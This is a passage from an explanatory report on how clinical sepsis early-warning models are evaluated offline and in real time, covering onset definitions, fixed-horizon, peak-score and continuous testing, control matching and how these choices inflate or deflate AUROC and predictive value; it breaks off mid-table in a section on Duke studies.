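# Offline and Real-Time Evaluation of Clinical Early-Warning Models

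## What does an early-warning model have to do at the bedside?

A clinical early-warning model is a program that repeatedly estimates, during a hospital stay, how likely a patient is to have a particular emergency in the coming hours, so that staff can act before it happens. Developers have built such models for sepsis, circulatory failure, dangerous potassium levels, hospital infection and death. They build and test many of them offline, on records of past stays. A hospital that adopts a model runs it in real time, on current patients. Accuracy figures from the two settings often differ, and much of the difference comes from how offline tests choose when the model makes its predictions.

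Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues, is one of the most common targets of early-warning models. It causes about 11 million deaths a year worldwide, according to the University of Michigan's *Surviving sepsis*, and treatment is urgent. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international guidance, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognition when a patient has septic shock or probable sepsis, and suggests a limit of three hours when sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for these limits as very low, but the limits still explain why hospitals want a warning before staff notice anything themselves.

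### One stay, hour by hour

An invented patient, a woman of 68, arrives on a surgical ward at 08:00 on a Monday after a bowel operation. A nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation on arrival and then roughly every four hours. The laboratory reports one set of blood results on Monday morning, all normal. At 20:00 her temperature is 37.9 °C and her pulse is 96. At midnight her pulse is 108 and she is breathing 24 times a minute. A doctor sees her at 02:00 on Tuesday, suspects an infection, takes blood at 02:20 for a culture (a test for bacteria) and starts an antibiotic at 03:10. The next blood results arrive at 07:00. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has risen from 0.9 to 1.4 mg/dL, and her platelet count has fallen from 210,000 to 130,000 per microlitre.

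Suppose the ward runs a sepsis model that rescores every patient on the hour. Some systems score more often. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025 according to its vendor, produces a score every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). In either case, the scores come more often than new data. At 23:00 the ward's model has to give a score with nothing newer than the 20:00 vital signs and a creatinine value from that morning. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, used a common method to handle such gaps. They carried the last value forward, used the average of the training patients where no earlier value existed, and gave the model markers for missing values.

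Patients are measured less often on general wards than in intensive care. In the intensive-care records from three US hospital systems described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), most vital signs had a new value about every hour and most laboratory tests about once a day. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) divided Danish ward records into regular time windows, and more than a third of the samples had no pulse reading and over 40% had no temperature reading. Much of the research uses MIMIC, a series of freely available databases of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) plots an example stay in which frequent vital signs exist only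 for the time in intensive care.

The ward has set an alarm threshold of 10%. Through Monday the woman's scores stay between 2% and 4%. They reach 7% after the evening measurements. The nurse enters the midnight measurements at 00:10, too late for the midnight score. The 01:00 score is the first to include them, and it jumps to 13% and sets off the alarm.

### How a record yields an onset time

Whether 01:00 was early depends on when the sepsis began, which no laboratory test can determine. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection" and acknowledged that no gold-standard diagnostic test exists. Researchers therefore look in the patient's record for evidence that infection was suspected and that organs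 were failing.

In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) identified suspected infection from what clinicians did, requiring both a culture and an antibiotic. The antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours if the culture came first, and the culture had to follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first. They dated the suspicion to the earlier of the two events. At the 12 Pennsylvania hospitals in their main cohort, that was a median of 4.2 hours after the start of the encounter, which leaves a model little time to gather data on many patients.

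Sepsis-3 measures organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives zero to four points to each of six systems: breathing, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. For example, a creatinine level between 1.2 and 1.9 mg/dL scores one point, as does a platelet count below 150,000. Sepsis-3 requires a rise of two points or more. Singer and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of patients with suspected infection and a score of at least two die in hospital. Seymour and colleagues looked for organ dysfunction from 48 hours before infection was suspected to 24 hours after. An update, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025), has since changed the thresholds, but Sepsis-3 was based on the original score.

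The woman on the surgical ward meets the rule. Her suspicion time is 02:20, and the 07:00 results add one point to her SOFA score for the kidneys and one for clotting. Reyna and colleagues set the onset at the earlier of the suspicion and the SOFA rise, provided the rise comes no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it, which gives 02:20. Do and colleagues use the time of the SOFA rise, 07:00, so the two definitions put her onset almost five hours apart.

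Under either rule, nobody on the ward could have identified the onset at 02:20, because the organ points did not exist until the morning. Reyna and colleagues also count an infection only if the antibiotics run for at least 72 consecutive hours, so the onset at 02:20 on Tuesday could not be confirmed under their rule until 03:10 on Friday. If the doctor had stopped the drug on Wednesday, the same woman with the same blood results would have had no sepsis onset under that rule. The rule was never meant to be applied in real time. Singer and colleagues state that SOFA is not a tool for managing patients, and they expected their criteria to help sort cases "once initial assessment and immediate management are completed".

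### The timeline

Five terms describe the timing of a prediction relative to the event. The table applies them to the 01:00 score, with onset at 02:20 and a model that predicts events within the next six hours.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction time | The moment at which the model produces a score, using only data up to then | 01:00 on Tuesday |
| Observation window | The stretch before the prediction time from which the model takes its inputs | 13:00 on Monday to 01:00 on Tuesday, if the window is 12 hours long |
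| Prediction horizon | The stretch after the prediction time in which the event must occur for the label to be positive | 01:00 to 07:00 on Tuesday |
| Onset | The time at which the recorded data first meet the chosen definition of the event | 02:20 on Tuesday |
| Lead time | The time between an alarm and the onset, or another stated event | 1 hour 20 minutes to onset; 2 hours 10 minutes to the first antibiotic |

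A model with a six-hour horizon may give much less than six hours' warning, because the label is positive whether the event comes in five hours or in five minutes. Here the alarm came 80 minutes ahead. Some developers leave a gap between the prediction time and the start of the window in which they look for the event, so that a correct prediction always leaves some time to act. Lauritsen and colleagues call this gap the lead window.

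The labels also depend on whether one counts scores or hospital stays. Between 08:00 on Monday and 02:00 on Tuesday, the model produces 19 scores. The first 13 are negative because the onset is more than six hours away. The last six, from 21:00 onwards, are positive. If the 02:00 score also exceeds the threshold, the model has caught two of the six. That is mediocre at the prediction level, where every score is a separate result, but the encounter level counts each hospital stay once, so her stay is a true positive.

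### Measuring accuracy

Most published figures come from a few measures, each of which can refer to stays or to single scores. Sensitivity is the share of positives that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of negatives that do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is the measure a nurse experiences. All three depend on the threshold the hospital sets. Lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

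The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It does not require a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC compares one positive with one negative, it does not depend on how rare positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets but a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward will get. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how positive predictive value (precision) changes as sensitivity (recall) rises. It does not use the true negatives, which are usually by far the largest group. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, so 0.10 is no better than chance when one case in ten is positive, but much better than chance when one in 500 is.

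A model is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities. Of the patients it gives a 40% risk, about 40 in 100 should go on to have the event. Lauritsen and colleagues cite a dementia model for which the observed figure was 10 in 100. Such a model may still rank patients well, since dividing every score by four would not change their order or the AUROC. But anyone who reads its 40% as a probability will overestimate the risk fourfold.

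Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 patients, 10% of whom develop sepsis, close to the 10.3% of stays in the Berlin intensive-care data of Do and colleagues. The model flags 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without, so about 47% of its 170 alarms are correct.

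The positive predictive value falls when we count patient-hours instead of patients. Most patients never develop sepsis, and those who do spend most of their stay far from the onset, so few hours are positive. If 0.2% of patient-hours are positive, then 200 out of 100,000 are, and the model flags 160 of them. It also flags a tenth of the other 99,800, which makes 9,980 false alarms. The positive predictive value is then about 1.6%, or one correct alarm in 63. To get back to 47% at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.8%.

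Lauritsen and colleagues sampled the same 19,976 hospital admissions, 6.25% of them with sepsis, in several ways. When they took one sample per admission, 12 hours before onset for the sepsis cases, there was one positive for every 15 negatives. When they took a sample every six hours throughout the stay, there was one positive for every 750 negatives. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 35% on the first set of samples and about 1% on the second.

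### What the bedside model cannot know

All of these calculations start from a list of prediction times. On the ward, the model scores the patient every hour, at 20:00, 21:00 and 22:00, regardless of what is about to happen to the patient. Testers working from a finished record can choose the prediction times, and many choose them based on when onset occurred. Of the 19 sepsis studies that Lauritsen and colleagues tabulated, nine used some version of a design that sets the prediction time at a fixed interval before onset.

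For the woman on the surgical ward, a six-hour version of this test counts back from the onset at 02:20 to 20:20 on Monday evening and uses only the score the model would give then, ignoring the rest of her stay. Lauritsen and colleagues object that the design depends on future information, and Do and colleagues point out that the onset time is not available in real clinical use. At 20:20 she has a slight temperature, like many patients on the day of an operation, and the staff have no way to know that onset is six hours away.

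A patient who goes home well has no onset to count back from, so the tester must either invent one or use the end of the stay. Neither time is available when the model runs live. It has to score the patient every hour until discharge, and each of those scores can set off a false alarm.

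## How are offline and real-time tests constructed?

A test of an early-warning model uses a list of pairs, each with one score and one label. The label is 1 if the event followed and 0 if it did not, and every accuracy measure is calculated from that list. Two teams with the same model and records can get different lists because they may make different choices about which hours to include, which of those count as positive, and what end point to use for patients who never have the event.

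Do and colleagues sort the common methods into fixed-horizon, peak-score and continuous evaluation. The same notation works for all of them. X(1:t) stands for a patient's data from admission up to hour t, and f for the model, so the score at hour t is

s(t) = f(X(1:t))

T is the hour of onset and h is the prediction horizon in hours. For example, suppose a model scores two invented intensive-care patients every hour, with h = 6. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 40, so T = 40. Patient B never develops sepsis and goes home at hour 90. Researchers call a patient like A a case and a patient like B a control.

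### Which scores count

Fixed-horizon evaluation uses a single score per patient, h hours before onset:

(s(T − h), y), where y is 1 for a case and 0 for a control

Patient A contributes the score s(34) with the label 1. The model can use everything in the record from hours 1 to 34, but its other scores don't affect the result, even if it had already flagged A at hour 20 or had raised and lowered its risk estimate all night.

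Testers usually repeat the test for several values of h to plot accuracy against hours before onset. In *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019), Michael Moor's group at ETH Zurich tested each model at eight horizons, from onset back to seven hours earlier, by withholding more and more of the latest data. Some teams instead retrain the model for each horizon, but a hospital could not use these models because staff would not know which one to consult.

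The method also needs at least h hours of data before onset. Moor's group excluded patients whose sepsis began less than seven hours into intensive care, and this and other filters reduced the number of cases from 1,797 to 570. A model running live also has to score patients like those excluded.

Peak-score evaluation also produces one pair per patient, but it takes the highest score from the whole stretch before onset:

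(highest s(t) for t < T, y)

For patient A, this method takes the highest of the 39 scores from hours 1 to 39. It uses the highest score because, if a hospital sets a fixed alarm threshold, that score exceeds it exactly when the model would have raised at least one alarm. The method ignores timing, so a peak at hour 3 counts as much as a peak at hour 39. To study the effect of the horizon under this method, Do and colleagues take the highest score from the last h hours only, which for A are hours 34 to 39.

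Continuous evaluation keeps a pair for every hour before onset:

(s(t), y(t)) for every t < T, where y(t) is 1 if t ≥ T − h and 0 otherwise

Patient A now contributes 39 pairs. The six from hours 34 to 39 are labeled 1, and the 33 from earlier hours, which fall outside the horizon, stay in the test with the label 0. A high score at hour 20 therefore counts as a false alarm, even though A develops sepsis 20 hours later. All of a control's hours are negative. Changing h only changes the labels, so testers can try several horizons without running the model again. With h = 12, A's hours 28 to 33 change from negative to positive. Longer stays produce more pairs, and Do and colleagues weight the scores to offset this.

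The table shows every pair the two patients produce. Patient B has two columns because the tester can either follow B to discharge or assign B an artificial onset, here at the same hour as A's.

| Method | Patient A, onset at hour 40 | Patient B, followed to discharge at hour 90 | Patient B, artificial onset at hour 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | s(34) with label 1 | s(84) with label 0 | s(34) with label 0 |
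| Peak-score | highest of s(1) to s(39), with label 1 | highest of s(1) to s(90), with label 0 | highest of s(1) to s(39), with label 0 |
| Continuous | s(1) to s(33), each with label 0; s(34) to s(39), each with label 1 | s(1) to s(90), each with label 0 | s(1) to s(39), each with label 0 |

When B is followed to discharge, the continuous test has 129 pairs, six of them positive. The other two methods have two pairs, one of them positive.

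Of the three, only continuous evaluation counts as real-time, because the model makes its predictions every hour whatever the outcome. It can be run on stored records without a live feed, as Do and colleagues did with Berlin records from 2012 to 2021. The tester uses the onset only to label the scores and to decide where a case's list ends. On a ward, the model would go on scoring patient A after hour 40, but the test leaves out those scores.

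### An onset for patients who never had one

Fixed-horizon evaluation cannot score patient B without a value for T, and peak-score evaluation uses T as the end of the period searched for the peak. Continuous evaluation doesn't need T for patient B, because B's labels are always 0. Researchers use the term "onset matching" for choosing an artificial onset for controls.

Without matching, T defaults to the end of the control's record. This is usually discharge, but Do and colleagues cut every stay at seven days, so the end point for a control who stays longer falls in the middle of treatment. A six-hour fixed-horizon test then compares A at hour 34, six hours before sepsis, with B at hour 84, six hours before going home. Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, rejected this comparison as too easy because controls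 are likely to be stable shortly before discharge.

Futoma and colleagues used relative matching instead. In 51,697 admissions to the Duke University Health System, they matched each sepsis stay with four other stays of similar length and patient characteristics. They then gave each control an artificial onset at the same fraction of its stay as the sepsis onset in the matched stay. If A leaves hospital at hour 120, A's sepsis began a third of the way through the stay, so B's artificial onset is hour 30 and the fixed-horizon test uses B's score at hour 24. The assumption is that hospital stays pass through similar stages at different speeds.

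Placing a control's onset at the same fraction of the stay as the case's may not be fair when cases stay much longer than controls. If a patient's sepsis began at hour 100 of a 400-hour stay, a control with a 140-hour stay would get an onset at hour 35, so the test would compare a patient on day five with one on day two. Pairing stays of similar length limits the problem, but Moor's group still worried that a neural network could exploit any remaining difference in length.

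They proposed absolute matching, which gives the control the same onset as the case in hours since admission, so B's artificial onset is hour 40. *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* assigned each case's onset to ten randomly chosen controls. This assumes that patients are comparable if they have been in intensive care for the same length of time. The median onset among the cases was 11.8 hours after admission, so about half of the controls also got an onset within the first 12 hours. Absolute matching only works if the control's record extends to the assigned onset. Do and colleagues therefore pair each control with a random case whose onset came no later than the end of the control's record. A control who left after 30 hours could not be paired with A, whose onset was at hour 40.

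Random matching picks a random hour of the control's stay as its onset. If the draw for B is hour 62, the fixed-horizon test uses the score at hour 56. Many teams restrict the draw, for example by excluding the first and last three hours. Two of the studies that Lauritsen and colleagues tabulated drew from a uniform distribution, so every hour of the stay was equally likely to be chosen as the onset. Real onsets cluster early in the stay, so the controls in these tests will on average have been in hospital longer than the cases.

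Patient B's score in the fixed-horizon test comes from hour 84, 24, 34 or 56, depending on the rule. Readers cannot tell what the model had to distinguish unless they know which rule the researchers used.

### What early studies did

Many early papers do not describe how their tests were constructed. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature up to July 2020 and found 22 eligible studies of sepsis prediction in intensive care. In 19 of them, models were trained "offline", on stretches of data that run up to the onset of sepsis, and tested by prediction horizon, the time remaining before onset. Two studies worked "online", with predictions at regular intervals in both training and testing. Despite the name, the online studies also used stored records. Both appear to have used the same ones, from a public competition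 that Reyna and colleagues ran in 2019, so continuous testing had hardly spread beyond a single project.

Two of the 22 studies were online and did not need to choose an onset for controls. Of the other 20, 14 gave no details of how they chose one, four used random matching, one used relative matching and one used absolute matching. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some teams had discarded controls to balance the two groups. Moor and colleagues concluded that they could not pool the results or identify the best method.

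They wanted researchers to keep using horizon tests, which show how many hours before onset the data contain a signal that a model can detect. They recommended that every study report its AUPRC for predictions made three or four hours before onset, and suggested absolute matching for the controls.

The argument for online tests is that no one has to invent an onset for the controls, and that a model trained this way has learned to update its prediction as new data arrive, as a hospital will require. However, accuracy at a given time from onset is harder to determine. Online testers also have to decide how long before or after onset an alarm still counts as correct. Reyna and colleagues did this with a score that rewards or penalises each prediction according to its timing. Moor and colleagues left open whether a model trained offline would predict sepsis early when running live.

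A single paper can use both approaches. Futoma and colleagues plotted accuracy at times up to 12 hours before the real or artificial onset, and also ran a "real-time" validation with hourly scores.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build tests around the onset. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, Thiboud, François and colleagues (2025) tested the SEPSI Score, a sepsis model for all departments of a hospital in Valenciennes, France. The test set had 5,270 stays, 121 of them with sepsis. For each sepsis patient, the model received the three hours of data ending at the onset, so this was in effect a fixed-horizon test with h = 0. For each control, they drew a random time from a distribution weighted towards the start of the stay, to imitate the timing of real onsets. This addresses the main objection to uniform random matching.

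The model's AUROC was 0.992 at onset (h = 0) and 0.74 three hours before. Much of the gap probably comes from how the study dates sepsis. Thiboud and colleagues set the onset at the hour when the SOFA score rises by two points, and the model's inputs include creatinine, platelets and the other measurements that make up SOFA. At h = 0, the data therefore already contain the change that defines the onset. SOFA itself had a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 0.944 at onset, but three hours earlier its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Thiboud and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of time windows favours the model. The AUROC of 0.74 is a much more informative measure of early warning than 0.992.

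The test also scored each control only once. Specificity was 98.7%, so about one control score in 77 was a false alarm. The median control stayed 5.9 days, long enough for 142 hourly scores. If the same rate held throughout the stay, those scores would include nearly two false alarms.

Two papers also take their data from a window next to the onset. *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics* (2026) considers two ways to align patient records. Left alignment starts every record at admission to intensive care, which staff know at the time, while right alignment counts back from the onset. The paper uses right alignment on the grounds that it better reflects how the disease develops, and about 43% of its samples are positive. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) also uses a reference time based on onset, with horizons of three and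 six hours, and about half of its patients have sepsis. The paper presents this balance as an advantage because it makes plain accuracy meaningful. That is true within the sample, but the share of correct alarms would be far lower on a ward.

Other recent work scores every hour. Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, describe a model that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next three, six and 12 hours. They label each hour t before onset with the rule

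y(t) = 1 if t < T ≤ t + h, and 0 otherwise

This is the same rule as in continuous evaluation above. For patients without sepsis, they set T to infinity, which makes every label 0 and removes the need for matching. They exclude the onset hour and everything after it from both training and testing. On MIMIC-IV, the newest of the public datasets they used, the AUROC at six hours was 0.939 and the AUPRC was 0.474.

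Ou and Li also report results per stay, counting a sepsis stay as detected if the model raises an alarm at any hour before onset. Suppose the model raises its only alarm for patient A at hour 10, 30 hours before onset. The alarm is a false positive at the prediction level, because onset is beyond the six-hour horizon, but the stay still counts as detected, with 30 hours' lead time. A reader who combines per-stay sensitivity with prediction-level precision would therefore be mixing two definitions of a correct alarm.

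Hourly scoring doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of patients either. One of the four datasets in *SepsisLens* comes from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays from many hospitals, and contains four controls for every case, so 20% of its stays involve sepsis. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) also uses eICU and makes the same hourly prediction of sepsis within six hours, but 4.6% of its 123,413 stays involve sepsis. These stays contain about 6.4 million hours. If six hours per sepsis stay count as positive, about 0.5% of all hours are positive.

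Terminology also varies between papers. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) uses "fixed-horizon forecasting" for a test in which the model predicts, hour by hour, whether onset will occur within the next 12 hours. This report calls this continuous evaluation, here done on a subset of hours. The test includes every positive hour but no more than 20 negative hours per stay, which raises the share of positives.

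"Real-time" is just as ambiguous. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight models that they classed as real-time because they use continuously updated or repeatedly sampled data. This describes the input but not how the researchers chose the prediction times. For three of the models, the review lists results at set numbers of hours before onset. One of these is a 2018 model by Nemati and colleagues, with horizons of four, six, eight and 12 hours. Moor and colleagues classified that study as a horizon test, while Lauritsen and colleagues describe it as a sliding window, in which the model predicts at each step whether onset will fall within a fixed period. Their disagreement shows that the phrase "six hours before onset" is not enough to identify a test.

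For any one model, prediction usually gets easier as onset approaches. Yet a September 2026 meta-analysis, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, found a pooled AUROC of 0.926 for 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead and 0.894 for eight studies with shorter lead times. This does not show that earlier prediction is more accurate, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely and the studies defined the prediction window differently. A May 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, found that many models described as early rely on measurements taken close to onset, so they may be detecting sepsis that is already under way.

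A test on a live feed uses the same kinds of pairs. Wong and colleagues collected prospective data immediately after each hospital in their study introduced the new Epic model. They identified sepsis cases with Sepsis-3 criteria and calculated the results for several time horizons. The content of X(1:t) differs between the two kinds of test. In a replay of stored records, it usually includes every measurement time-stamped up to hour t, while on a live feed it includes only what has reached the system by then. For the woman on the surgical ward, a replay could use the midnight vital signs for the midnight score, but the live model could not use them until 01:00.

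## Why does counting back from onset make the task look easier?

An AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups of scores, so it depends on which scores are in each group as well as on the model. Counting back from onset selects different scores for both groups than using the model on a hospital ward would. The AUROC can therefore change even when the model, the patients and the records stay the same.

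### Two ways of sampling the same stays

As before, T is the hour of onset, h is the horizon and X(1:t) is everything in the record up to hour t. Let T* be the end point that the tester assigns to a control, which may be discharge or a matched onset. A fixed-horizon test draws its data from two distributions:

positives: P( X(1:T − h) | the patient develops sepsis )

negatives: P( X(1:T* − h) | the patient never develops sepsis )

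Each patient supplies one draw, and the tester has to know how the stay turned out to find the right hour. On a ward, the model scores every hour of every stay. This amounts to picking an hour t at random from all the hours before onset or discharge, and finding out the label later:

positives: P( X(1:t) | t < T ≤ t + h )

negatives: P( X(1:t) | T > t + h ), where T is infinite for patients who never develop sepsis

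Both tests use later events to label patients, but only the onset-aligned test also uses them to choose the hour at which to test the model. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) argue that testers should count from a reference point that does not depend on the outcome, such as admission. When they did so, their own AUROCs for death and low potassium fell. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the error from sampling cases unevenly along the path to disease "temporal bias".

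Most of the ward's negatives come from patients who never develop sepsis, but a share w comes from patients who will develop it more than h hours later. A fixed-horizon test includes no scores from this second group.

### What changes when the tester picks the hour

Patients usually look more abnormal as onset approaches, so a test at onset, or an hour before, scores every case when the signal is strongest. A live model with a six-hour horizon must also detect cases five or six hours before onset. Counting further back makes the test harder, and it can become harder than continuous evaluation. A fixed-horizon test at six hours scores every case at the far edge of the horizon, whereas continuous evaluation also includes the easier hours closer to onset. This may partly explain why Do and colleagues got a lower AUROC from fixed-horizon than from continuous evaluation on their Berlin data.

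The choice of controls matters just as much. Without onset matching, the tester scores controls shortly before discharge, when they are well enough to leave. Do and colleagues found that predicted risk fell markedly as unmatched controls approached discharge. In matched controls it stayed higher, closer to that of the sepsis patients. Sherman and colleagues describe the same contrast for mortality. A patient about to go home has healthier measurements than one about to die, so comparing the two amounts to "picking the easier examples".

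A live model also has to score the hours before discharge, so Do and colleagues consider continuous evaluation without matching the closest to clinical practice. The distortion comes from using one of those hours to represent the whole stay, as with hour 84 for patient B in the earlier example.

The length of the record can also reveal the class. Moor and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a model could be detecting only that one group has shorter stays. That difference may not hold at another hospital. Do and colleagues report that in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, the median intensive-care stay was 0.8 days for patients with sepsis and 1.7 days for controls. In Berlin, the medians were 2.0 days with sepsis and 1.0 without, so an association between short stays and sepsis learned from the Boston data would be reversed.

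Removing the hour of stay from the inputs does not solve this, because a model can estimate the hour from other data. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, a classifier predicted which of two records from the same patient came first. The records were taken 6 to 24 hours apart during a stay without sepsis. The classifier's AUROC was 0.718, and it was still 0.634 using only how often staff had measured each variable, without the results.

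The same study measured how much timing helps to predict sepsis within 12 hours in patients the model had not seen. The hour of stay alone gave an AUROC of 0.728, and adding the measurement counts raised it to 0.761. Adding the clinical values raised it only to 0.779. Staff know how long a patient has been in hospital, so a live model may legitimately use the hour of stay. In an onset-aligned test, however, the rule for choosing T* partly determines how the hour of stay relates to the class, so a model can score higher by using a pattern that the tester created.

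Differences in length of stay can also make the model look worse. Under peak-score evaluation, a long stay gives a control more chances to get a high score by accident, and Do and colleagues found that matching the onsets raised the AUROC for this type of evaluation.

Fixed-horizon tests also leave out the hours that are hardest to classify. These include the early hours of future cases such as patient A, when the patient may already show signs of deterioration, as Do and colleagues point out. The tests can also leave out the worst hours of a control's stay. If B has a fever and a racing pulse at hour 50 and later recovers, a test at hour 84 doesn't show whether the model would have raised a false alarm then.

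The tester also sets the ratio of cases to controls, which changes the positive predictive value but not the AUROC. The earlier model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 67% with four controls per case and 44% with ten, the ratio Moor's group at ETH Zurich used in its matching. Neither figure applies to a ward where one patient-hour in several hundred is positive.

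Finally, some inputs, such as total length of stay, are not known until the stay is over. Sherman and colleagues found length of stay among the inputs of a published sepsis model for intensive care, and they regard such inputs as a clear sign that researchers selected their examples by looking backwards. The highest creatinine level of the whole stay or the diagnoses on the discharge letter would cause the same problem.

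Rules for excluding patients can also depend on the future. Lauritsen and colleagues left out admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, and acknowledge that nobody could apply this rule prospectively. On the first morning, staff cannot tell which patients will still be there the next day, so a live model has to score them all. Even a test that scores every hour can contain a different kind of hindsight, which comes from the orders of clinicians who already suspect sepsis.

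### A worked example

A simple model of the scores shows how these effects add up. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the groups differ only in their means. The difference between a random case's score and a random control's score is then also normal, with a variance of 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ( (mean of cases − mean of controls) / √2 )

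Suppose that cases have a mean score of 1.5 one hour before onset and that controls have a mean of −0.5 near discharge. The difference is 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the tester uses the same model but scores the controls in mid-stay, when their mean is 0, the AUROC falls to Φ(1.06), or 0.86.

Even a fall of 0.06 means many more false alarms. To catch 80% of these cases, a hospital has to set the alarm threshold at 0.66. About 12% of scores near discharge exceed this threshold, compared with 26% in mid-stay. If the hospital relied on the first test, it would get about twice as many false alarms from mid-stay patients as it expected.

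Now add the early hours of future cases to the negatives. Suppose these patients are already somewhat unwell and have a mean score of 1.0. The AUROC of a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts:

AUROC = (1 − w) × Φ(1.5/√2) + w × Φ(0.5/√2) = (1 − w) × 0.856 + w × 0.638

If future cases supply a tenth of the negative hours, the AUROC falls to 0.83. The size of this fall depends on w. If one stay in ten is like A's and the other nine are like B's, future cases supply about 4% of the negative hours, and the AUROC falls by less than 0.01. In a test with equal numbers of each, future cases supply 27%, and the AUROC falls by 0.06. The problem is bigger for individual alarms than for these averages, because 63% of the early hours exceed the threshold of 0.66.

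A live model must also recognise cases throughout the horizon. Suppose the mean score of cases rises in equal steps from 1.0 six hours before onset to 1.5 one hour before. The table shows the result of each change.

| Hours scored for cases | Hours scored as negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One hour before onset | Controls near discharge | 0.92 |
| One hour before onset | Controls in mid-stay | 0.86 |
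| One hour before onset | 90% controls in mid-stay, 10% early hours of future cases | 0.83 |
| All six hours before onset | 90% controls in mid-stay, 10% early hours of future cases | 0.79 |
| Six hours before onset | Controls in mid-stay | 0.76 |

The last row is a matched fixed-horizon test at six hours, and its AUROC is lower than that of the more realistic test above it. Counting back from onset therefore does not always inflate the result. The inflation is greatest when the test takes cases close to onset and controls close to discharge. On a real ward, some control hours would also be close to discharge, which would raise the fourth figure slightly.

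### Matching and hourly scoring at Duke

Joseph Futoma's group at Duke University changed its sampling between two papers in 2017. The earlier one, *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier*, used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate the missing values between irregular measurements, then a neural network to classify the patient. According to Moor and colleagues, this paper compared sepsis patients at onset with controls at discharge. They report a "drastic drop in performance" when the group introduced relative matching in the later paper.

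Futoma and colleagues do not give the two results side by side, so the later paper does not show how large the drop was. They called the unmatched task "too easy" because controls are so stable before discharge. Their definition of sepsis makes the contrast between cases and controls especially sharp. It required at least two persistently abnormal vital signs, a blood culture and a laboratory sign of early organ failure, and few patients go home in that condition. A model could do well on the unmatched test by telling sick patients from healthy ones, without learning anything specific to sepsis.

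The later paper compared the models with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a general deterioration score that checks seven variables against normal ranges. Duke had already used an alarm based on NEWS, and nurses cancelled 63.4% of its alerts. In the matched test, at four hours before onset and 80% sensitivity, NEWS gave 3.2 false alarms for every true one. The earlier Gaussian-process model gave 2.2, and the best of the new versions gave about 1.4.

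These figures depend on the ratio of controls to cases, which Futoma and colleagues set at four to one in their matching. If the test data kept that ratio, 1.4 false alarms per true alarm means that the best model flagged 28% of controls, since 0.28 × 4 / 0.8 = 1.4. By the same calculation, the earlier model flagged 44% and NEWS 64%. With 15 controls per case, the best model would give more than five false alarms per true alarm, even if it flagged the same shares of cases and controls. The four-to-one ratio roughly matches the share of Duke admissions with sepsis, which was 21.4%, but we can infer little from it about the share of hours.

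Because the matched test still relies on knowing the onset, Futoma and colleagues added their hourly "real-time" validation. Any score above a chosen threshold counted as an alarm. They classified the stays by these rules:

| Stay | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
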